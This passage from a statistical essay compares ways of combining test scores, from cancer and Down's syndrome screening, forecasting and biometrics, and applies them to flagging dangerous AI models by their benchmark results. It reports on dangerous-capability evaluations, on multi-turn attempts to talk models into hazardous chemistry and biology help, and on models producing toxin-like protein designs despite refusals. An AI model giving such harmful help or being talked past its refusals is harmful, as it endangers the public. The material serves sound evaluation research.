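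Adding three more markers raised the AUC in the last year before diagnosis from 0.82 to 0.84, or to 0.83 after a correction for overfitting. These scores were weighted sums of logarithms, and a likelihood ratio might have raised the AUC more. In Bansal and Pepe's simulations, weighted sums fell well short of the best score when markers had a correlation above 0.5 among the sick alone. Three of the markers here had correlations of up to 0.74 with each other among women within a year of diagnosis, but almost none among healthy women.

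### Why the panels lost their advantage

A simplified example shows how a panel can perform much better than its best marker in diagnosed patients but worse than that marker in blood taken before diagnosis. Suppose that a main marker and three extra ones are independent and normally distributed, with the same variability in patients and healthy people. In diagnosed patients, the main marker averages two standard deviations higher than in healthy people, and each extra marker averages one higher. In blood taken before diagnosis, the main marker averages 1.5 standard deviations higher than in healthy people, and the extra markers are no higher.

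| Score | AUC in diagnosed patients | AUC before diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Main marker alone | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum fitted to diagnosed patients | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Plain average | 0.96 | 0.70 |

With these distributions, the weighted sum is the best possible score for diagnosed patients. Before diagnosis, the extra markers only add noise. The noise affects the plain average most because it gives the extra markers as much weight as the main marker. Refitting the weights on blood taken before diagnosis would remove the noise by giving the extra markers no weight, but the score would then be no better than the main marker alone.

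Markers can lose accuracy like this because diagnosed patients tend to have more advanced tumours. In Terry and colleagues' data from the last year before diagnosis, CA-125 had an AUC of 0.87 for cancers that had spread widely when found, but 0.65 for those still confined to the ovary, though there were only 16 of these. Differences in how researchers choose patients and healthy controls can also create a gap between the two groups that has nothing to do with cancer.

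Down's syndrome screening avoided most of these problems. The extra chromosome is normally present from conception, so an affected fetus at 16 weeks has the same condition that doctors would diagnose at birth, whereas a woman who will be diagnosed with ovarian cancer in two years may have a tiny tumour or none. Wald and colleagues also used blood from routine antenatal care, where doctors would use the test. Chromosome analysis leaves little doubt about which pregnancies are affected. The original sample was small, but the researchers were fitting a simple model to three markers on a scale that suited it. Later researchers could pool their data because the biology had not changed.

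An AI model whose dangerous capability is already obvious is the equivalent of a diagnosed patient. A score fitted to such models could give a lot of weight to benchmarks on which results rise only well after a model has crossed the threshold. It could therefore miss borderline models, which are the most important ones to find in screening.

More recent panels have the same problem. *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection* (2024) reports a four-marker panel that detected 75% of early-stage cancers at a false positive rate of 2%, compared with 62% for CA-125. The researchers tested the panel on women whose data they had not used to develop it, but those with cancer had already been diagnosed, as in the studies that misled earlier researchers.

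### Repeated tests and and-or rules

Measuring CA-125 repeatedly has helped more than adding other markers. A large British trial used an algorithm that calculates each woman's risk from her series of annual results, so a level that is normal for most women can still be flagged if it has been rising. According to The ASCO Post, the algorithm would have detected 87.1% of cancers, while three fixed thresholds on the latest result would have detected 41.3%, 48.4% and 66.5%. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a risk calculation and a simple rule in a real screening programme. The three thresholds must have had different false positive rates, so at most one could have matched the algorithm's, and part of the gap may reflect a different number of false alarms. The algorithm also used earlier results, which the fixed thresholds ignored.

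*Improved early detection of ovarian cancer using longitudinal multimarker models* (2020) combined the two approaches by following several markers over time in blood taken before diagnosis. The resulting scores significantly outperformed CA-125, but the researchers tested them on only 28 cancers and could not rule out overfitting.

Prostate cancer screening can use a simpler rule than a likelihood ratio or a weighted sum. The usual test flags men whose level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is above 4 nanograms per millilitre. Cancer tends to raise total PSA but lower the share that circulates freely in the blood. An alternative rule therefore flags men whose total is above 10, and also those whose total is above 3 if less than 20% of it is free. *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer* (Etzioni, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2003) cites a study in which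 a rule of this kind had both a higher detection rate and a lower false positive rate than the usual test.

Clinicians like such rules because they are easy to interpret. The liver cancer rule in the previous section, which flagged anyone with at least one high marker, detected more cancers but also produced many more false positives. The PSA rule limits false positives by requiring a second warning sign when the first is weak. Etzioni and colleagues showed that the best and-or rule at each false positive rate matches the risk score if the risk follows and-or combinations of thresholds. They used an algorithm to search for the thresholds and cross-validation to decide how complicated the rule should be.

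## Equal weights against fitted weights in forecasting, psychology and biometrics

Psychologists combine test scores to predict how students will do, economists combine forecasts, and engineers combine face and fingerprint scores to check people's identities. Researchers in all three fields have compared equal weights with fitted ones on new data. In psychology and economics, equal weights have often done as well or better. In biometrics, likelihood ratios did better in the largest comparison, but the researchers had tens of thousands of labelled cases.

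### Students and psychiatric patients

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects studies that compared weighted sums with expert judgment. An improper model's weights aren't optimally fitted to the data. They may be equal, random or guessed. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of the comparisons. The correlations for fitted weights were measured on people whose data weren't used for the fitting.

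| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by staff | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights predicted clearly better than equal weights only in the first study, which had 78 people per predictor. The second study had nine people per predictor, and its fitted weights gave a correlation of 0.69 on the same students used to fit them, so much of their apparent advantage was overfitting. Sums with either kind of weight predicted better than the experts in all three studies.

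According to Dawes, researchers may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. By this rule, a regulator with ten benchmarks would need 150 to 200 fully assessed models, and probably more if few of them were positive. The rule is only rough. In the third study, the researchers fitted three weights to half the students, about 18 per predictor, and still did worse than with equal weights.

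Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. Suppose X and Y have the same spread. If they are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although one gives Y four times as much relative weight as the other. If X and Y correlate at 0.7, as related benchmarks might, the sums correlate at 0.96. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the sums correlate at only 0.50. Even sums with random weights, given the right signs, predicted about as well on average as formulas that imitated the experts.

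Equal weights can still favour some tests over others. Dawes stresses that the scores must first have the same spread, because otherwise the most variable one dominates. The choice of tests also affects the weighting. In the 1970s, Denver's policymakers could not agree on how to weigh three properties of police bullets: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Two researchers gave the three equal weights, and the city adopted the bullet that this weighting favoured. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding injury counted about twice as much as stopping power. Similarly, a regulator who averages four biology benchmarks and one programming benchmark gives biology 80% of the weight.

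### How much equal weights can lose

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights explain almost as much of an outcome's variance as the best weights, even when the best weights are known exactly. With one predictor, the loss in the share of variance explained is the square of the error in the weight. If the best weight is 0.9, the predictor explains 81% of the variance with that weight and 80% with a weight of 0.8 or 1.

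Wainer then took several uncorrelated predictors whose best weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave each a weight of 0.5. The paper gives the expected loss as 1/96 of the variance per predictor, but it should be 1/48, because the average squared distance from the middle of an interval of width 0.5 is 0.5²/12. With three predictors, the best weights would explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights would explain about six percentage points less, which is still a modest loss.

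Wainer adds that the loss is the same for any interval of this width. That is less reassuring if the best weights range from 0 to 0.5, because some predictors are then nearly useless. With ten such predictors, the best weights explain 83% of the variance on average, and equal weights explain 21 percentage points less. Wainer advised dropping weak predictors and those with an unclear direction before adding up the rest, so equal weights still depend on someone choosing the tests well.

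### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists often have several forecasts of the same quantity, such as next year's inflation. The plain average of these forecasts is often more accurate in practice than a weighted average, even though in theory the best weighted average can't be worse. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015).

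In 2016, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explained it by pointing out that the theory treats the weights as fixed, whereas forecasters have to estimate them. Suppose that a forecaster gives weight w to the first forecast and 1 − w to the second. If the estimate of w is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, then

variance of the combined error = variance with the best weight + var(w) × variance of the difference between the forecasts

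If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.600, compared with 0.625 under equal weights. The difference between the forecasts has a variance of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so estimating the weight adds 2.5 times the variance of the estimated weight. The advantage of 0.025 over equal weights disappears when the variance of the estimated weight reaches 0.01, a standard error of 0.1.

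That is also the distance between the best weight, 0.6, and one half. For any pair of forecasts, equal weights do better than a fitted weight when the standard error of the fitted weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half. The last column of the next table shows how many past forecasts it takes for the two to be equal, if the errors are normal and the forecaster fits the weight by regression.

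| Error variances | Best weight on the first | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights | Past forecasts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.524 | 0.525 | about 440 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 26 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 10 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 1.250 | 4 |

When the forecasts are about equally good, finding the best weights takes a lot of data and gains almost nothing. Fitting also adds more variance as the number of forecasts grows. With 50 past observations, it raises the variance about 2% above the best possible for two forecasts and about 22% for ten.

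Claeskens and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasts a million times, estimating the weight from 30 past observations. When the forecasts were equally good, the fitted weight raised the error variance by 3% to 4% compared with equal weights. When they were most unequal, it lowered the variance by about 16%. A simpler weight, which ignored the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, lowered the variance by 14% in that case and never raised it by much more than 1%. Such weights can't be negative, so they miss the gains from negative weights described earlier.

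Besides estimation error, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* mentions changes in the economy as a possible cause. These changes make old weights wrong for new data, much as changes in the population of AI models would.

A failure to find a difference also doesn't prove that there isn't one. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated forecasts whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, and used half of each sample to fit the weights and half to test them. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, a standard test detected the fitted weights' advantage over equal weights less than half the time. A regulator that had assessed 50 models would be very unlikely to show that one reasonable score beats another. Frazier and colleagues found that the puzzle disappears if forecasters fit their models and the weights together in one step. A regulator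 usually can't do this, because the benchmarks already exist.

Equal weights also suit economic forecasts better than they suit benchmarks, because the forecasts being combined all estimate the same quantity on the same scale, and a higher forecast always points to a higher outcome.

### Faces, voices and fingerprints

Biometric systems are closer to screening because they sort cases into two groups. A system scores how well a new face or fingerprint matches a stored one and accepts the person if the score is high enough. True matches are the positives and impostors are the negatives.

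In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) combined three tests of identity for 37 people. They set each threshold so that the system wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted people at the same rate. This error rate was 12.2% for the front of the face, 8.5% for the profile and 1.4% for the voice.

They first converted each test's score to a probability that the person was genuine. Multiplying the probabilities for each answer (genuine or not) and comparing the products is equivalent to using the likelihood ratio if the tests are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. This product rule had an error rate of 1.4%, no better than the voice test alone. Adding the probabilities instead gave an error rate of 0.7%.

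Kittler and colleagues attribute the result to the effect of errors in the estimated probabilities. Suppose three tests give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 that someone is genuine. The product rule compares 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 with 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and accepts the person. If the third test wrongly gives 0.001 instead of 0.1, the products are about 0.0008 and 0.01, and the rule rejects the person. The average probability falls only from 0.63 to 0.60. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the product rule did worse than any of the four methods it combined, because a single probability of zero could rule out the right answer.

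The evidence from the 37 people is weak, though, because one wrong rejection among 37 genuine attempts is already 2.7%, which is more than the difference between 0.7% and 1.4%. The product rule also doesn't always fail. *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998) found that it was the best way to combine linear classifiers. The sum rule differs from averaging raw benchmark scores, because it needs labelled cases to convert each score to a probability.

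In *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2006) used far more data, from about 187,000 people, 64,867 of whom provided true matches. They compared eight ways of combining scores from three face and three fingerprint systems, at a false positive rate of one in 10,000. Multiplying likelihood ratios was consistently the most accurate method. Logistic regression and a weighted sum with fitted weights usually came close. Adding raw scores worked well mainly when one system had scored two fingers of the same person, so the scores were similar in scale and informativeness.

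The methods differed most when combining a face with a fingerprint. At this false positive rate, the face systems recognised 72% to 78% of true matches and the fingerprint systems 93% to 99.5%. Giving all the scores the same spread before adding them often helped, but not reliably. In an appendix to *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, Ulery, Fellner and colleagues (2006) warn that the weaker test in such a sum can drag down the stronger one.

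The winning method was simpler than a full likelihood ratio. Ulery and colleagues estimated a separate ratio for each test and multiplied the ratios, putting most of their effort into converting each score accurately. This method avoids estimating a density in many dimensions but assumes that the tests are independent. That is probably close to true for a face and a fingerprint, but AI benchmarks often measure overlapping abilities. Combining a face with a fingerprint reduced missed matches by 64% to 85%, while combining two systems' scores for the same fingerprint reduced them by only 8% to 33%.

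One of their other methods needs only negative cases, which suits a regulator who has few positive models. It replaces each score with the share of negatives that score at least as high, and multiplies the shares. If 5% of negative models do at least as well as a new model on biology and 20% do at least as well on programming, the result is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and smaller numbers are more suspicious. This method usually performed nearly as well as the likelihood ratios.

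*Neyman-Pearson biometric score fusion as an extension of the sum rule* (2007) helps explain why. Multiplying the shares is the same as adding their logarithms, and for ROC curves of a certain shape, this sum ranks cases exactly as the likelihood ratio does. For example, the true positive rate on each of two independent benchmarks might be the square root of the false positive rate. If a share x of negatives reach a given score, the likelihood ratio at that score is the slope of the curve there, 1/(2√x). The product of the two ratios then depends only on the product of the two shares.

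### Few positives, unequal tests and wrong directions

The choice between equal and fitted weights depends on how many labelled cases there are, how unequal the tests are and whether higher scores on every test indicate the same thing. The table below shows how these factors interact for the regulator with 10 positive and 40 negative models. Benchmarks A and B are uncorrelated, with normal scores and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Positive models average one point higher than negative ones on A. The fitted weight for each benchmark is the difference between the two groups' sample means, and this difference has a standard error of 0.35.

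| True difference in means on B | AUC of the average | Typical AUC with fitted weights | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

When B is half as informative as A, the two methods tie. If B is useless or points the wrong way, weights fitted to as few as ten positive models are better than equal weights. A regulator can often avoid the cases in the last two rows by dropping or reversing benchmarks, as Wainer advised. But it isn't always obvious which benchmarks to drop or reverse, since the best weight can be negative even for a benchmark on which positive models do better.

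The table favours fitted weights because it assumes that the regulator already knows the spreads and correlations, which would normally have to be estimated too, and because it has only two benchmarks. With ten uncorrelated benchmarks that each have a difference of 0.5, the average has an AUC of 0.87, while fitted weights typically reach 0.82.

### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A regulator can also use weights that fall between equal and fitted ones. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018) describes equal weights as an extreme form of regularisation, which adds some bias to reduce random error. Shrinkage, a milder form, moves the fitted weights part of the way towards equality.

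In the forecasting example, the best weight was 0.6, and a fitted weight with a standard error of 0.1 did no better than equal weights. Both gave a variance of 0.625. Moving the fitted weight halfway to 0.5 gives it an average of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.05. The variance is then 0.600 + 2.5 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.6125, which is better than either. In general, if g is the distance of the best weight from one half and s is the standard error, the best share of the fitted adjustment to keep is

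g² / (g² + s²)

With a standard error of 0.2, for example, the forecaster should keep only a fifth of it.

Nobody knows g in advance, so the regulator has to guess the amount of shrinkage or estimate it by cross-validation. Ordinary ridge regression, a common method of shrinkage, pulls weights towards zero rather than towards each other. To shrink towards equality, the regulator can put the average of the standardised scores into a logistic regression and add a separate adjustment for each benchmark, with a penalty on large adjustments. A very heavy penalty gives the same ranking as the average, and no penalty gives ordinary logistic regression. With only ten positive models, cross-validation will estimate the best penalty imprecisely, so a fairly heavy penalty is safer unless there is good reason to think some benchmarks are much more informative than others.

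## How AI benchmark scores are distributed and combined today

Developers and researchers usually reduce an AI model's benchmark results to one number by averaging them, and sometimes by estimating a single underlying ability. Neither method uses information about which models are dangerous. Both rank models by general ability, in almost the same order, but some measures of dangerous behaviour do not follow that order.

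### Plain averages

Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that nearly all AI evaluations report simple averages, which treat every question as equally informative. Averaging also assumes that errors are random and cancel out. Jo and Wilson doubt that this holds for AI models, whose answers can change systematically with the phrasing of a question or the conversation around it.

An average over several benchmarks also changes meaning whenever someone changes the list of benchmarks. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, needed a stable measure of ability to study how quickly AI models lose market share. They looked at the composite index of Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs the same tests on most available models. The organisation had published three named versions of the index since 2024 and had rescaled it at least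 five more times without renaming it. After a rescaling, the same models typically had between 56% and 88% of their old scores, so an unchanged model with 60 points could drop to between 34 and 53. A regulator with a fixed threshold of 50 would have had to reset it each time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known alternative to an average is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each AI model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and assume that

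score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope is how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly, that is, the best models soon get nearly everything right.

The formula resembles Rasch's, but it applies to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. The next table uses Ho and colleagues' ability estimates for four models, along with two invented benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a slope of 4, and the easy one has a difficulty of 1.5 and the hard one 2.5.

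| Model | Estimated ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 60% | 3% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 87% | 11% | 49% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 96% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 65% | 82% |

The average ranks the four models in order of ability. This always happens if every model takes every benchmark and the scores contain no noise, because each score rises with ability.

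With noise, the two can differ. Ho and colleagues fit the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the real scores by least squares. Each percentage point by which a model's score differs from the predicted score p then affects its estimated ability in proportion to α × p × (1 − p). An extra point on the hard benchmark affects GPT-5's estimated ability about 23 times as much as an extra point on the easy one. For GPT-4, the easy benchmark counts about nine times as much as the hard one. The index therefore gives little weight to tests that are far too easy or too hard for a given model, which no fixed set of weights can do.

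Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI now rescales it so that GPT-5 has 150 points. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports scores on that scale of 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven more benchmarks were added to the index in July.

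Ho and colleagues compared ability on this scale with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, to check whether the scale relates to anything outside the benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a certain success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The R-squared, the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.85. Each additional unit of ability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had enough data for the same analysis, and their median R-squared was 0.62.

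This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks works better than choosing one. But only about 26 models in the index had time horizons, so the check used about ten. Six single benchmarks had a higher R-squared than the index, though these were calculated from even fewer models. Ability and time horizons have also both risen steadily over the years, and any two measures that improve with each new generation of models will correlate.

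### Indices in system cards and safety research

The method has since been used for more specific purposes. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, launched a dashboard in 2026 with results from more than a dozen tests for models from nine companies. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, built the same way as Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It concludes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was a major advance in this ability.

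The AI developer Anthropic introduced its own version in April 2026, in its system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To find out whether AI was already speeding up AI research, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the index for its earlier models and another for its later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means ability is rising twice as fast as before.

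Anthropic treats this as a way to rule out a danger. If progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it, and if it has, someone must find out why. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ended. Anthropic then interviewed the researchers involved, surveyed its staff and followed up early reports of major contributions by the model. It concluded that human research explained the gains it could identify. The index served as a screen before a fuller assessment, although it screened for a change in the trend rather than for a dangerous model.

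The system card also shows how much such an index depends on the benchmarks in it. Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It recalculated the index 100 times with a random 80% of the benchmarks each time, and the error bars for the new model were large. Anthropic still kept the index in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on it.

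In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a single number that measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different dangerous capabilities. A benchmark index would at least reflect the difference if it included the right tests.

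### Ceilings and floors

Because the curve is S-shaped, scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve. On the easy benchmark in the table above, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 27 percentage points apart, while o1 and GPT-5, which differ just as much in ability, are only three points apart. On the hard benchmark, the weakest models bunch together near zero. Whether scores bunch near the top or the bottom depends mostly on how old the benchmark is and which models the evaluators include.

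Scores on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities have reached their ceilings quickly. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public multiple-choice tests were already saturated. One exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57.4% on Anthropic's version. It had also succeeded in all ten attempts at each challenge that Anthropic gave it from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

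Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model poses little extra risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Evaluators can therefore still use a saturated test to clear weak models. Because such a test can no longer rank strong models, Anthropic has stopped reporting research tasks with a maximum score. It also found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so even an index designed to handle saturation couldn't score the model precisely.

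Converting scores to log odds undoes the curve. It also makes the difference between 98% and 99% about 18 times as large as the difference between 50% and 51%. That is reasonable if the extra point reflects ability, but on a 100-question test the point is a single answer, and the answer key may contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used log odds but first raised scores below 0.5% to 0.5% and lowered scores above 99.5% to 99.5%, much as Wald and colleagues truncated extreme blood results. As with the blood markers, the choice of scale matters for a likelihood ratio only because the ratio has to be estimated.

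Safety measures can be even further from a normal distribution. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins. Twenty models refused fewer than 5% of the requests, five refused more than 90%, and the other seven were in between. The share of requests that produced a convincing result ranged from 0% to 50.7%, but was below 2% for 12 models. A mean and standard deviation would not describe either measure well.

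### How closely benchmarks move together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark results that capture the most variation between models. The first captures about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive, and those on the 12 most important benchmarks range only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average. If all the benchmarks had the same spread and were equally correlated, that share of the variation would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between any two.

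That figure may not apply to screening. A likelihood ratio depends on the correlations between benchmarks within the positive models and within the negative ones, while Epoch AI's analysis pools models of very different strength. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of ability and independent noise, and each has a variance of 1 across all models. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 0.5. If ability has a variance of only 0.25 among negative models, the correlation within that group is 0.2. Benchmarks may therefore overlap less within each group than published correlations suggest.

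When one ability mostly determines models' benchmark results, the formula for combining the results makes little difference to the ranking, as the earlier argument about Rasch's model suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimated a single ability score for each of 733 model versions from 40 sets of benchmark results. Within each version of the Artificial Analysis index, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the index.

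Either measure would be adequate for a study of general capability, but the choice matters a little more to a regulator who flags only the top models. If both scores were normally distributed, their top tenths would have about 91% of models in common at a rank correlation of 0.99, but only about 72% at 0.91.

But the agreement shows only that two summaries of general ability are alike, not that either one identifies dangerous models. If a developer trained a model specifically on virology and its score on one of 38 benchmarks rose by 40 percentage points, the average would rise by about one point. The Epoch index would treat most of the jump as noise, because it assumes that a model has no special strengths.

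Models do have particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, a weighted sum of benchmark scores, shows a similar pattern. Models score high on it if they are good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and four of the top five are versions of Claude Sonnet. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. There may be one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may work on many separate skills at once. In the second case, benchmark scores would stay correlated only as long as developers kept working on everything, and a company could build a model that was dangerous in one field and ordinary in the rest.

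The second component is only borderline significant, so it is weak evidence for separate skills. Epoch AI used scores from similar models to fill in missing ones, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

### Knowledge, defence and harm

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, reject single scores for dangerous capabilities altogether. They tested 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology, and measured three steps on the way to misuse:

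- Knowledge is the model's estimated ability on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects.
- Defence is how well the model holds out against an AI agent that tries, over several turns, to talk it into helping.
- Harm is how usable the model's answers are when it does comply. Jin and colleagues report it together with how often the model does not.

Across the 12 models, the correlations between knowledge, defence and harm ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in defence, and those with strong defences did not give less usable answers when they complied. With only 12 models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.76 for the lowest correlation and from about 0 to 0.86 for the highest, so the true correlations could be close to zero or stronger than those between typical benchmarks.

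Jin and colleagues also object to merging the measures because their units differ, writing that "summing a logit, a rubric score, and a proportion would be meaningless". This is a fair criticism of a plain average, but not of the likelihood ratio, which stays the same when the units change. Doctors who screen for Down's syndrome already use it to combine hormone levels with the mother's age. A low correlation between measures isn't a reason to keep them apart either, because combining tests usually helps most when they don't repeat each other.

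Other parts of the objection still hold. A likelihood ratio needs a definition of a positive model, and the three measures suggest different ones, so combining them makes sense only after someone has chosen which question the screening should answer. Knowledge is a property of the model itself, whereas defence depends partly on filters that the company can add or remove. In some cases, these filters silently blocked up to 78.6% of exchanges. A knowledgeable model with strong defences is positive if the regulator is asking about capability, but perhaps negative if the question is whether the public can misuse the product.

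The ratio also requires results for all three measures on the same models under the same conditions. Jin and colleagues designed their tests to provide this because existing benchmarks didn't. On a 100-point scale, their AI judge gave scores 23.8 points higher than human experts did for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. A constant error cancels out if the same judge grades every model, but not if the regulator changes judges or the error varies between models. Twelve models are also far too few to estimate how three measures are distributed together in two groups.

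### Refusals and biological risk

Quan and colleagues' protein study gives a clearer example of a pattern that a weighted sum misses. They sent 631 requests to each of the 32 models and checked every response with software. A response counted as functionally harmful if the model complied, the result looked like a real protein and a classifier predicted that it would be toxic. No one made the proteins, so the results are only a computer's estimate of risk.

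The rank correlation between how often a model refused and how often it produced a harmful result was close to zero (−0.05). But among the 27 models that refused less than 90% of requests, it was +0.47, so models that refused more also tended to produce harmful results more often. Grouping the published results shows why the two figures differ. The table counts a model as positive if at least 20% of its responses were harmful, which is Quan and colleagues' cut-off for high risk.

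| Refusal rate | Models | Average share of harmful responses | Positive models | Negative models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 20 | 13.1% | 7 | 13 | 0.9 |
| 5% to 43% | 7 | 24.0% | 5 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Above 90% | 5 | 0.3% | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The risk rises and then falls as refusals increase. A weighted sum gives refusals either a positive or a negative weight, so it always puts the middle group between the other two. Ranking the groups from least to most refusal gives an AUC of 0.52, and the reverse order gives 0.48. Ranking them by likelihood ratio gives 0.73. That figure is optimistic, because it comes from the same 32 models that determined the order of the groups, and two of the seven models in the middle group refused barely over 5% of requests.

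Quan and colleagues attribute the pattern to biological ability. Models that refused some requests were on average better at producing proteins than those that refused almost none, and ability strongly predicted harmful responses even after the researchers controlled for refusals. A regulator who could measure ability separately would not need such an odd curve. The share of harmful responses is the share of requests that a model answers multiplied by the share of its answers that are harmful. Taking logarithms turns this product into an equally weighted sum.

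The multiplication also separates how often a model answers from how capable it is. DeepSeek-V3 refused no requests and GPT-5.2 refused 42.3%, yet about 24% of responses were harmful for both. GPT-5.2's harmful share rises to 42% when only the requests it answered are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.3% and looks almost harmless in the overall results, but about seven of its 11 answers were harmful. Eleven answers are weak evidence, particularly because the model's own refusals determined the sample, but they are still a good reason not to treat refusal as a lack of capability, since users may find a way around the refusals.

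Some evaluators therefore assess capabilities and safeguards separately. SecureBio reports both models' biological capabilities and the strength of their safeguards. Anthropic's September system card covers two versions of the same model, and the company tests the one with fewer safeguards to measure underlying capability.

### Flagging a model on any one test

Companies often give each test its own threshold instead of combining the scores. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered a score notable if it was above 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks and above the experts' average of 0.221 on the virology questions. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the tasks and 0.574 on the questions. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.79, 0.91 and 0.483. Opus 4.6 passed two of the three thresholds and missed the other by 0.01, so whether it counts as notable overall depends on how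 the evaluator combines the passes.

The most cautious rule flags any model that passes at least one test. OpenAI's two-stage process seems similar, because its safety group can end a review early only if a model stays below the thresholds. The opposite rule flags only models that pass every test. This makes sense if each test measures something a dangerous model must be able to do, so that failing one test is enough to clear a model. The next table applies these rules to the earlier example with two pass/fail benchmarks, A and B.

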